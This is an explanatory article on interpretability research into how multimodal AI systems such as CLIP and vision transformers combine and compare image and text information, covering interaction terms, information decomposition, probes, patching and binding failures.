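# Where AI systems combine and compare information from separate parts

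## What it means to compare, and how researchers look for the place

Many AI systems take in information through separate parts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, usually has an image encoder in front of a language model. A robot controller receives a camera image and a written instruction. Other systems run several expert networks, or several language models, and combine their outputs into one answer. The word "component" covers these parts and also smaller units inside a network, as long as each processes its own input or does its own work.

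Every such system combines its separate streams of information somewhere. In some designs, the place is visible in the code as a formula that takes both streams as inputs. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, the place is not visible in the code because every layer repeats the same operations, and training determines which of them combine picture and text. Finding the place is a task for interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks.

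A model that receives two streams of information may not use the right one. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) tested models that process pictures, sound and text by asking them questions about a clip's soundtrack. They swapped pictures and soundtracks between clips, so that a cello might be on screen while a trumpet played. In both model families they tested, swapping the picture changed the answer about as much as swapping the sound. Ordinary test clips do not reveal this, because their picture and sound usually support the same answer.

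### Transformers in outline

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces for text and patches for images. Each token has one position in the sequence, and each position has a representation, a long list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. A typical layer updates these representations in two ways. First, attention heads copy information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it may draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the representation at the final position into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

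*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of such a network as the sum of many small updates, with the feed-forward layers acting as a memory for facts. In the common kind of vision-language model it covers, a small bridge module converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside the text.

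Only attention moves information between positions, so information about the picture can reach the word "dog" in a question only through an attention head. The comparison that tests whether the picture and the word agree may happen in the head itself, whose attention weights depend on products of numbers from two positions. It may also happen later, in a feed-forward layer, after heads have brought information about both to the same position.

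### Combination, comparison and arbitration

A system given a photo of a dog captioned "cat" combines the two inputs when it brings information from both into one representation or output. A search index that files the pair under both "dog" and "cat" has combined them, but nothing in the index records that the photo and caption conflict.

A comparison is a computation whose result depends on how two pieces of information relate (same, different, larger, contradictory), not on either alone. For example, checking whether the caption "cat" fits a photo of a dog requires a comparison, because neither the photo nor the caption is enough to give the answer.

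Arbitration means choosing which of two conflicting sources decides the output. Suppose a system is given a photo of a dog with the caption "cat" and asked, "What animal is this?" It can answer "dog" without comparing the two, by always following the picture whatever the caption is. A different system might compute internally that the photo and caption disagree and still answer "cat". The answer alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a system detected the conflict.

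### The interaction term

A grid of four inputs separates adding from matching. Let the first number be 1 if the photo shows a dog and 0 if it shows a cat, and let the second be 1 or 0 for the captions "dog" and "cat". The dog captioned "cat" is then (1,0). If f is the system's output, the interaction term is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction term measures how much the effect of changing the photo depends on the caption. If a system's output is the sum of one contribution from the photo and one from the caption, changing the photo has the same effect with either caption, so the term is zero.

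| System | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match detector | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Adding system | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding system, output in log-odds | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The same system, output in probabilities | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | about −0.28 |

For the match detector, replacing the cat photo with a dog photo raises the score by 1 under the caption "dog" and lowers it by 1 under the caption "cat", so the two effects differ by 2. For the adding system, the same replacement raises the score by 1 under both captions, so the difference is 0.

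The last two rows describe the same system. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability, and each input adds exactly 2 on that scale. Converting to probabilities compresses differences near 1, so the first input raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but the second raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98. This looks like an interaction, but the system only adds. Ma and Lin use the safer log-odds scale, measuring the difference between the log-probabilities of two candidate answers. Their interaction term is the same four-cell sum, divided by two.

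The choice of scale matters less for matching. An additive score f cannot lie above a threshold for both matching pairs and below it for both mismatched pairs, because additivity makes f(1,1) + f(0,0) equal to f(1,0) + f(0,1). Stretching the scale doesn't change this. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) note that an additive model can fit 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one binary text feature and one binary image feature. The exceptions are "same" and "different".

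The test can miss other comparisons. A system can find the larger of two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, but subtraction is additive, so its interaction term is zero. An interaction can also occur without a comparison. An alarm that goes off only for a dog photo with the caption "dog" has outputs 1, 0, 0, 0 and an interaction term of 1, but it doesn't detect that a cat photo matches the caption "cat". Researchers therefore need to look at the pattern of all four outputs as well as the interaction term.

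### Whether multimodal models use interactions at all

For whole datasets, which don't come in neat grids of four, Hessel and Lee introduced empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). EMAP takes N image-text pairs and runs a trained model on all N² combinations, including the mismatched ones. Averaging a text's scores over all images gives that text's own contribution, and averaging an image's scores over all texts gives the image's. The sum of the two, minus the overall mean, is the prediction of the purely additive system closest to the model in squared error. On a grid of four, the gap between the original score f(1,1) and its projection is exactly a quarter of the interaction term. The match detector's projection is 0.5 in every cell, so it can't distinguish a match from a mismatch.

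If the projection does not lower accuracy, the model did not need interactions on that dataset. As a check, Hessel and Lee built artificial data in which the right label depended on the product of two vectors. A neural network scored 99.0% on it, while its projection scored 53.8%, close to guessing. They then tested LXMERT, a strong image-and-text transformer of the time, on two question-answering datasets balanced so that neither input alone would be enough. Projection lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The projections still scored well above the 23.4% and 18.1% from always giving the most common answer.

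By contrast, the projection barely lowered performance on six of seven tasks without such balancing, which were drawn from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit posts. On one Twitter sentiment task, an additive model reached 76.1%, the best interactive model 80.9%, and the projection of that interactive model 80.7%. The projection removed the interactions between text and picture but kept nearly all of the gain over the additive model. Someone who compared only the two models would have wrongly credited that gain to the interactions.

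Those models are now outdated, and work on newer ones gives mixed results. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) examined 23 multiple-choice benchmarks by replacing either the image or the question with one from another example. Their main results come from a majority vote of three models with 8 to 34 billion parameters, and they repeated part of the test on others, up to Qwen3-VL. Only four datasets (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) depended on the two inputs jointly and on neither alone. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, accuracy was still almost 35 points above chance when the image was replaced. Larger models did not reliably depend less on single inputs, and sometimes depended on them more. Swapping is less precise than EMAP, however, because a model that merely adds two partial clues also loses accuracy under either swap. The method therefore points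 to an interaction only where accuracy falls to about chance under both swaps.

Newer models can still answer many benchmark questions about images without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) removed the images from MMMU, a college-level benchmark, and tested five recent models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5. It found that 51.2% of the questions could be solved from the text alone.

Other follow-up work uses a measure called InterSHAP to estimate what share of a model's output behaviour comes from interactions. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applied it to four model designs that predict the survival of brain-tumour patients. A concordance index measured how well each model ranked patients by survival. The design with the lowest interaction share, 3.03%, had an index of 0.814, while the simplest network had the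 highest share, 4.82%, and an index of only 0.636. Four designs are too few for a general rule, but they show that accuracy can rise without more interaction. Most recently, *MSCR* (2026) tested a training method of the same name, which raised the interaction share in all three settings with the architecture held fixed. An architecture that permits interactions therefore does not determine how much a trained model uses them.

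### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Information theory offers a second way to describe the same distinction, one that applies to probabilities over many inputs. Its basic quantity, mutual information, is the average amount of uncertainty about one variable that knowledge of another removes, in bits. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources give about a target into parts that never fall below zero. In the notation that *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses for vision and language,

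I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.

R is redundant information, which either source supplies. For example, a dog photo and the caption "dog" both identify the animal. U_V and U_L are unique information, which only one source supplies, such as the colour of the dog's coat when only the photo shows it. S is synergistic information, which requires both sources, such as whether the photo and caption match.

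In the match case, let the two inputs be independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Knowing only the first input leaves the odds of a match even, so that input gives zero bits of information about Y. This information equals R + U_V, and neither term can be negative, so both are zero. By the same reasoning for the second input, U_L is zero. Together, the inputs determine Y, so they give one bit of information about it, all of which is synergy.

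But synergy is broader than matching. One of Williams and Beer's examples has three equally likely outcomes. The first input shows whether one outcome occurred, the second shows whether another did, and the third outcome is certain only when the inputs together rule out the other two. Their measure assigns a third of a bit to synergy here, although the system only eliminates possibilities.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, estimated the four parts for 26 models on four benchmarks, using a later definition of redundancy. They ran each model with both inputs, then replaced the image or the text with noise of matching scale. On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.75) and lost more accuracy when the image was removed. On a medical benchmark and on Reefknot,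 a hallucination test, models relied more on language. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found a broadly similar division with 20 models and six benchmarks.

The results of Xiu and colleagues are in tension with the swapping experiments. They count MMBench among the benchmarks that synergy dominates, but Madaan and colleagues report that models do far better than chance on it when given the image and an unrelated question. Part of the gap may come from method. After the question is swapped, a model can still use the answer options, whereas noise removes all of the text input. Madaan and colleagues also measure accuracy, while Xiu and colleagues measure the model's own predictions and call their measure correlational.

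### Probes, the logit lens, knockouts and patching

None of these quantities gives a location. For that, researchers have to open the network, and they rely mainly on four tools.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact from a model's internal state. A researcher runs the model on many labelled inputs, saves the running representation at a chosen layer and position, trains the probe on some of the saved states and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the state contains the fact, provided that the probe does better than the wording of the text alone would allow, but it does not show that the model uses the fact. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2-Audio, a language model with audio input. Five directions specific to audio accounted for 97.6% of the variance in the signal that the audio side passed to the language model, yet deleting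 them slightly improved the model's predictions. Deleting five text-aligned directions, which accounted for 1.8% of the variance, made the predictions worse.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output matrix that normally follows the last layer to the representation at an intermediate layer, to show which words would be most probable if the network stopped there. Repeating this at each layer shows where the model starts to favour an answer. When the lens gives no meaningful words, the layer may still hold the information in a form that the output matrix does not decode. Xiu and colleagues used the lens to follow synergy through the layers of several models. Synergy typically emerged in the middle-to-late layers and rose sharply at the last one. They left out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them.

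Probes and lenses leave the computation as it is. A knockout interferes with it by blocking attention between chosen positions. Before an attention head converts its raw scores into weights, the transformer adds a mask M to them, which is 0 where position j may draw on position i and minus infinity where it may not. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, write the knockout of a set of connections r as

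M̂(i, j) = M(i, j) − ∞ if (i, j) is in r, and M̂(i, j) = M(i, j) otherwise.

The conversion to weights involves an exponential, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the blocked positions get a weight of zero and the remaining weights increase so that the total is still 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the knockout blocks the first position, they become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. To test whether the final position takes its answer directly from the image, r would contain every pair of an image position and the final position.

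A collapse in accuracy shows that the model could not do the task without those connections. If accuracy holds, the inference is weaker, because the model may never have used the connections, the information may have travelled through the text positions, or the knockout may have activated a backup route that the model does not normally use.

Patching replaces an internal state instead of cutting a connection. The researcher prepares two inputs with the same question but different images, both of which the model answers correctly. The researcher runs the model on the second input and saves its representations at chosen positions in one layer. Then the researcher runs the model on the first input, replaces the representations at those positions with the saved ones, and lets the computation continue. If the output moves towards the second input's answer, the saved representations carried information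 that the later layers use. Researchers trace the information through the network by repeating this at each layer, separately for image positions, text positions and the final position.

The restoration score measures how far the output moves:

(P_patched − P_first) / (P_second − P_first).

All three terms are probabilities of the second input's answer, measured after patching, on the untouched first input, and on the second input. If that probability is 0.05 on the first input, 0.85 on the second and 0.65 after patching, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, meaning the patch moved the probability three quarters of the way to its value on the second input. Salazar and colleagues clip the score to the range from 0 to 1, so a patch that moves the probability in the wrong direction counts as having no effect.

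A high score doesn't show whether the state held the result of a comparison or only one of the things being compared, but the choice of inputs can help distinguish these cases. Suppose the model has to say whether a caption fits its picture. The first input is the dog captioned "cat", and the second is a bird captioned "bird". The researcher copies the state at a single position from the bird run into the dog run. If that position held only the identity of the pictured animal, the later layers would now compare a bird with the word "cat", and the answer should remain "no". If the answer changes to "yes", the position held either the verdict or both the pictured animal and the one named in the caption.

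## CLIP: an image and a caption meet in one dot product

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits an image. It is a dual encoder, in which one network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a second network turns the caption into a vector with the same number of entries. Neither network receives input from the other. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is calculated by scaling both to length 1 and taking their dot product, that is, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

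During training, CLIP takes a batch of B images with their captions and computes all B² image-caption scores, of which B belong to matching pairs. The loss is low when each image scores higher with its own caption than with the others, and each caption scores higher with its own image. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, a search engine can compute the vectors of millions of images in advance and compare each new query's vector with them.

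The code therefore shows that the image and caption are compared only in the dot product. But the score is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of the image matched which words.

### Splitting the score into pairs

Suppose the encoders simply add up vectors for the parts of their input. The image shows a dog, with the vector (0.8, 0), on grass, with the vector (0, 0.6). The caption mentions a "dog", (0.6, 0), and a "beach", (0, −0.8). The image vector is then (0.8, 0.6) and the caption vector (0.6, −0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same score splits into four pairs:

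| | "dog" | "beach" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the image | +0.48 | 0 | +0.48 |
| Grass in the image | 0 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Total | +0.48 | −0.48 | 0 |

The total of 0 hides a match between the dog and the word "dog" and a mismatch between the grass and the word "beach".

Ordinary attribution methods give each input feature one number for its share of the output. Applied to the image, such a method yields at best the totals in the right-hand column, which show that the grass lowers the score but not which word is responsible. Totals also can't distinguish a model that matches the dog with "dog" and the grass with "grass" from one that matches the dog with "grass" and the grass with "dog", if each match adds +1. Every part of the picture and every word gets the same total in both models. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*,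 conclude that similarity scores need second-order methods, which attribute the output to pairs of features.

### Deriving the attribution

Real encoders do more than add up parts, so the entries of the table are not directly available. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a way to estimate them for any differentiable dual encoder. Let g be the image encoder, h the text encoder, a the image features and b the text features. The score is

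f(a, b) = Σ_k g_k(a) h_k(b),

where k runs over the numbers in the output vectors. The method also needs two uninformative reference inputs: a black image, r_a, and a sequence of padding tokens, r_b, which are the blanks that fill up short captions. The derivation starts from

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b).

This is the interaction term, with the references in the role of 0, so contributions from one input alone cancel out.

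The difference between a function's values at two points equals the integral of its derivative along a path between those points. Applying this to both inputs turns the four terms into a double integral of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂y_j, summed over all image features i and text features j. The mixed derivative measures how much the effect of changing image feature i depends on text feature j.

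Because g depends only on the image and h only on the caption, this derivative is a sum of products, Σ_k (∂g_k/∂x_i)(∂h_k/∂y_j), and the double integral splits into one integral for each encoder. This step would not work for a model whose image and text layers exchange information.

Moeller and colleagues then take the straight path from each reference to the actual input. For the image, this is x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α going from 0 to 1. Along it, the integral becomes (a − r_a)_i J^a_ki, where

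J^a_ki = the average of ∂g_k/∂x_i over the path.

A table of such derivatives is a Jacobian, so the method goes by the name of integrated Jacobians. The text side works in the same way, and the contribution of a pair of features is

A_ij = (a − r_a)_i · (Σ_k J^a_ki J^b_kj) · (b − r_b)_j.

Summing the entries for one image patch and one word piece gives a single number for that pair. If the encoders only add up parts and the references are zero vectors, the formula gives exactly the table above.

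These numbers fall short of a full account of the score in three ways. First, a sum over 50 steps approximates each integral, with an error that shrinks as the number of steps grows. Second, the contributions add up to the four-term expression, which approximates the score f(a, b) only if the black image and the padding tokens produce scores near zero. Third, the experiments attribute the score to the encoders' second-last layer instead of the raw input. At that layer, the position of the word "dog" also holds information from other words, and Opitz and colleagues warn against treating such positions as if they were the input words. They also describe a version for text encoders whose contributions add up exactly to the score, but it requires fine-tuning the model first.

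### What CLIP matches

If the attributions are right, removing the image patches with the highest values should lower the score quickly. Moeller and colleagues measured the area under the falling score curve, where smaller is better. For OpenAI's model, the area was 16.3 with their method, against 20.5 when patches were removed at random. None of the four other methods they tested did clearly better than random. For text, another method, InteractionLIME, did about as well as theirs.

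They also compared the attributions with boxes that people had drawn around objects. For each object in a caption, they checked whether the patch with the highest attribution lay inside that object's box. With OpenAI's model, it did in 79.0% of about 3,500 cases from COCO, a large collection of captioned photos, and in 72.1% of about 8,000 cases from another collection, Flickr30k. The best rival method reached 54.6% and 51.4%. A model with the same architecture but trained on the public LAION data scored only 63.3% on COCO. Fine-tuning it on COCO captions, with ordinary contrastive training and no boxes, raised this to 83.2%. The results also varied greatly by object. In the LAION model before fine-tuning, an average of 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the right box, but only 7% for "snowboard".

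Some contributions are negative, as in the example of the grass and the beach. For images with two different objects, Moeller and colleagues found that the attribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. They also replaced one object in each of 100 COCO captions with a plausible wrong one. The score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution to the object's region. On a larger set of automatically generated captions, the attribution fell in only 74.1% of cases. A mismatch therefore often lowers CLIP's score, but in about a third of the two-object cases the wrong object did not. Objects that usually appear together, such as those in a bathroom or on a tennis court, accounted for about half of the worst failures.

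### Predicting where people look

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) used these attributions to model a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide in which people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. When they heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before the speaker mentioned it. After "The boy will move", they looked at various movable objects.

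Shankar and colleagues ran four CLIP models on the original 18 scenes. At each word, they added up the attributions of all words so far, set negative totals to zero and scaled the rest to sum to 1. They then subtracted the other objects' average attribution from that of the target, such as the cake. Before the noun, this difference was 0.267 higher for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move" (p < 0.001). At the noun, the gap between the verbs fell to 0.033, which was not significant. A version that used only the text encoder, comparing the sentence with written object names, showed no significant effect.

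The result depends on several choices. Without the scaling and the removal of negative values, no model showed the effect. Shankar and colleagues regard negative attributions as unreliable, whereas Moeller and colleagues interpret them as penalties for mismatches. Shankar and colleagues also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target negative attributions as soon as the verb appeared. CLIP's text encoder lets each word draw only on earlier words, which should keep "cake" from influencing "eat". But the Jacobian measures changes in the whole sentence's vector, so the later noun can still affect how much weight "eat" receives. Even without that influence, the models may only have learned that "eat" and cakes go together. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the original human experiment cannot rule it out either.

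### Which colour belongs to which object

CLIP can match the word "dog" with an image of a dog more easily than it can track which attribute belongs to which object. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often scores "a blue square and an orange triangle" as highly as the correct caption. Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour because the model seems to treat a caption as an unordered collection of words. If the encoders represent only the sum of "orange", "blue", "square" and "triangle", both captions have the same vector, and no comparison can tell them apart. If the vectors differ, the problem is how the dot product compares them with the image's vector.

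Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the two explanations separately. They first confirmed the failure by having CLIP choose between the right caption and one with swapped attributes, a task where guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 56% on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with coloured shapes, and 50% on PUG:SPARE, which shows coloured animals.

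Koishigarina and colleagues then trained separate linear probes on the image vectors and the caption vectors. Each probe predicted the colour of one object, such as the cube, in scenes with two objects. On combinations of objects absent from the training data, the probes reached 96% for CLEVR images and 100% for captions. They compare this with a chance level of 12%, for eight colours. That baseline is too low to test binding, because a probe that could detect both colours but not which belonged to the cube would be right about 56% of the time. As a stricter control, they trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP's 30-point lead over this control on images is strong evidence that it binds colours to objects, but its lead on captions is only 15 points.

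The image vectors also passed a visual search test. A linear classifier had to use them to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own comparison with captions remained at chance.

To repair this, Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and multiplied the caption vector by a trained matrix M before taking the dot product, so the score became g(a) · M h(b). They trained M with correct captions and captions with swapped words. For the larger CLIP model, M has about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in the encoders.

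| Test | CLIP | With the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, swapped colours | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPARE, swapped colours | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Real photos, attributes (ARO) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Real photos, relations (ARO) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Real captions, word order (ARO, COCO part) | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, naming the main object | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The first two rows show test results with a matrix trained on the same kind of scene, and the other rows use a smaller CLIP model and a matrix trained on COCO. Scores on word order rose greatly, so the caption vectors must have contained usable information about it. Scores on attributes rose much less in real photos than in the synthetic scenes, and the matrix made CLIP worse at naming single objects.

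A more serious limit is that the repair rarely works on color-shape pairs missing from the training data. In the main experiments, the training data could include a brown cube beside a blue sphere, and the test a brown cube beside a red cylinder. When pairs such as "brown cube" were left out of training entirely, the matrix reached only 1.29% on scenes containing them. In earlier work by Lewis and colleagues, fully fine-tuning CLIP had yielded 0.25%.

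*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, suggests why. They found that a CLIP vector for a scene is approximately the sum of one vector per object. Subtracting the average vector for one object and adding that of another produced a vector that behaved like the one for the edited scene. This explains why the probes succeed, since "red cube" has its own vector. But no simple rule produces that vector from the vectors for "red" and "cube". Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on unseen pairs. The predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but for CLIP's image encoder, the right pairings could be recovered in at most 20% of cases.

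The failure therefore has two parts. For familiar pairs, both encoders hold the information but the original dot product doesn't use it, and a matrix can correct this. For new pairs, the two encoders share no rule for building the object's vector, so the matrix can't align their vectors.

This is not an inherent limit of dual encoders. Uselis and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on synthetic scenes, written as token sequences instead of pictures. When there were 400 possible objects, models trained on about half of them handled the rest well. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% to 40% was enough. In the successful models, a formula that multiplies the colour and shape vectors predicted the scene vectors well, but one that only adds them failed. A dot product can therefore compare bound objects if both encoders have already bound each object's features in a compatible way.

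Two other studies look at binding inside single encoders. *TIE* (2026) found that in the first layer of CLIP's text encoder, attention is stronger between an attribute and its own object than between unrelated words. Attention scores separated the two kinds of pair with an AUC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but mostly because an adjective usually stands next to its noun. After correcting for distance, the AUC fell to 0.65. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) studied DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, and found that probes using products of pairs of numbers recovered more binding information than linear probes. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that an encoder lacks the information.

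### The modality gap

CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the space they share. Researchers call this separation the modality gap and usually measure it as the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that matching pairs can also lie far apart. A low cosine similarity can therefore still indicate a good match if the other captions score lower.

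Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. According to the overview in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Liang and colleagues traced it to the two networks' random starting weights, which place images and text in different narrow cones, and to a training loss that fails to bring them together. Other experiments found that the starting weights were not responsible.

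It may seem natural to blame the gap for the swapped captions, but a simple calculation speaks against this. Suppose the gap comes from adding a fixed vector m to every image vector g and a fixed vector n to every caption vector h. The dot product becomes

(g + m) · (h + n) = g · h + m · h + g · n + m · n.

Each of the three extra terms depends on the caption alone, the image alone, or neither, so the interaction term does not change. The term m · h can still raise one caption's score relative to another's, but it does so by the same amount for every image, so removing such a shift cannot repair binding. The calculation is only a guide to the real CLIP, which scales vectors to length 1 and in which the gap may not be a uniform shift.

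The matrix experiment supports the same conclusion. On CLEVR, where the matrix raised accuracy from 58% to 95%, Koishigarina and colleagues found that the modality gap grew slightly. The gap shrank on three other datasets.

The gap can matter for other tasks. *CLIP-RD* (2026) cites Liang and colleagues' finding that changing the gap's size affects accuracy and fairness in zero-shot classification, where CLIP labels an image by comparing it with a caption for each class. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reviews work which found that closing the gap helped with retrieving images and captions, but that classification accuracy was not strongly related to the gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, while classification accuracy did not improve steadily. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports mismatches between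 gap reduction and performance across several datasets and correction methods. A gap of zero means only that the two averages coincide, so each image could still lie closest to the wrong caption.

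## Vision transformers judging whether two objects are the same

CLIP's code has an explicit formula for comparing an image with a caption, but none for comparing two objects in the same image. The common versions of CLIP's image encoder are vision transformers, which are transformers whose tokens are image patches. When such a network judges whether two objects are the same, the comparison could happen in almost any layer.

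In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for where vision transformers compare two objects. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on two same-or-different tasks, then examined and altered the models' internal states.

### Two tasks

In the simpler task, each image shows two small objects on a white background. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, giving 256 possible objects. The correct answer is "same" if both shape and colour match, and "different" otherwise. The training set has 6,400 images, half of them "same". Lepori and colleagues varied the colour of every pixel slightly at random so that a network could not solve the task by comparing single pixels.

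In the harder task, relational match-to-sample, the network receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether each pair matches, then whether the two answers agree. Two identical stars alongside two identical crosses count as "same", and so do two mismatched pairs. Children younger than six struggle with tasks like this.

After fine-tuning, the CLIP encoder reached 99.3% accuracy with new images on the simpler task and 98.3% on the harder one. Guessing would score 50% on both.

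### From attention within objects to attention between them

The main CLIP model has 12 layers, numbered from 0, and each object fills exactly four patches. For every attention head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went to the same object, the other object or the background, averaging over 1,000 images.

Attention within objects peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the simpler task and at layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs then peaked at a later layer. One would expect a network to solve the task in this order, first processing the objects, then comparing the objects in each pair, then comparing the two verdicts. Lepori and colleagues call the processing of objects the perceptual stage and the comparisons the relational stage.

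One attention head in layer 1 linked the left and right patches of the same object. By layer 5, another head linked all four patches of each object, and a head in layer 6 linked the patches of one object with those of the other. Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not what that information is or whether the model's answer depends on it.

### Swapping a shape or a colour

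Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of patching that replaces only part of a representation, to find out what the perceptual stage produces. Ordinary patching copies everything at a position, so it can't show whether a network stores an object's shape separately from its colour. Copying only some of the numbers in the representation may not help either, because a network can spread each property over many of them.

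Suppose a representation has two numbers, shape + colour and shape − colour. An object with shape 3 and colour 1 is then (4, 2), and an object with shape 5 and colour 2 is (7, 3). Copying the second object's second number into the first object gives (4, 3), which stands for shape 3.5 and colour 0.5, so both properties have changed. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees puts shape on one axis and colour on the other. Copying only the colour coordinate and rotating back gives (5, 1), which stands for shape 3 and colour 2.

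In a real network the right rotation is unknown, so DAS finds it by training. If h_base is the representation to be changed and h_source is the one that supplies the property, the new representation is

h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source],

where R is a rotation matrix, m is a list of zeros and ones that selects coordinates, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The network itself stays fixed. Training adjusts R and m until the network gives the answers that would be correct if only the chosen property had changed.

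The choice of images rules out the simpler explanation that DAS copies the source image's answer rather than an object's colour. Suppose an image has an orange and a brown object of the same shape, so the answer is "different". The source image contains a brown object, and its answer is also "different". If DAS copies only the brown colour into the orange object, the two objects match and the answer should change to "same". Copying the source image's answer would leave it as "different".

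In both CLIP and DINOv2, the swaps worked for shape and colour in the early layers. From layer 5 onwards, swaps in CLIP did no better than chance, presumably because the network had already used the two properties. Training R and m gives DAS many chances to find something that works, and Lepori and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that, if misused, it can find structure that a network does not rely on. As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the source image, and this changed the answers no more often than chance. The images in the harder task rule out fewer alternative explanations, because copying a verdict instead of a property would give the expected answer about half the time. This may be why success stayed near 50% in the deep layers.

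A network with separate codes for 16 shapes and 16 colours could still have memorised which codes match. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the colour or shape codes of both objects with invented ones. If the network compares codes rather than recalling memorised matches, giving both objects the same invented code should change its answer from "different" to "same", and giving them different codes should do the reverse. Codes made by adding those of two real objects worked well, and averages worked somewhat less well. Codes with each number drawn separately from a realistic range had limited success, and entirely random codes had none. The results were best in layers 2 and 3.

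The comparison therefore extends beyond memorised objects, but unlike a general test of equality, it does not work for arbitrary inputs. The failure with random codes is harder to interpret, because several layers process the codes before the objects exchange information, and those layers may distort unfamiliar codes.

### A verdict that is readable but no longer used

In the harder task, the network must determine whether the objects in each pair are the same before it can give the final answer. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to read this intermediate judgment from the patches of a pair. In CLIP, the probes' accuracy reached its ceiling at about layer 5 and stayed there through the remaining layers.

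A linear probe also gives a direction for each verdict ("same" or "different"), a list of numbers that can be added to a representation. Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably made the network treat the pair as mismatched and flipped its final answer. The same direction worked for pairs with various shapes and colours. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect, so the flips did not come just from disturbing the representation.

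After layer 5, the effect of the intervention dropped sharply, even though the probe still decoded the model's verdict almost perfectly. Someone relying on the probe alone would conclude that the verdict at these positions matters through the last layer.

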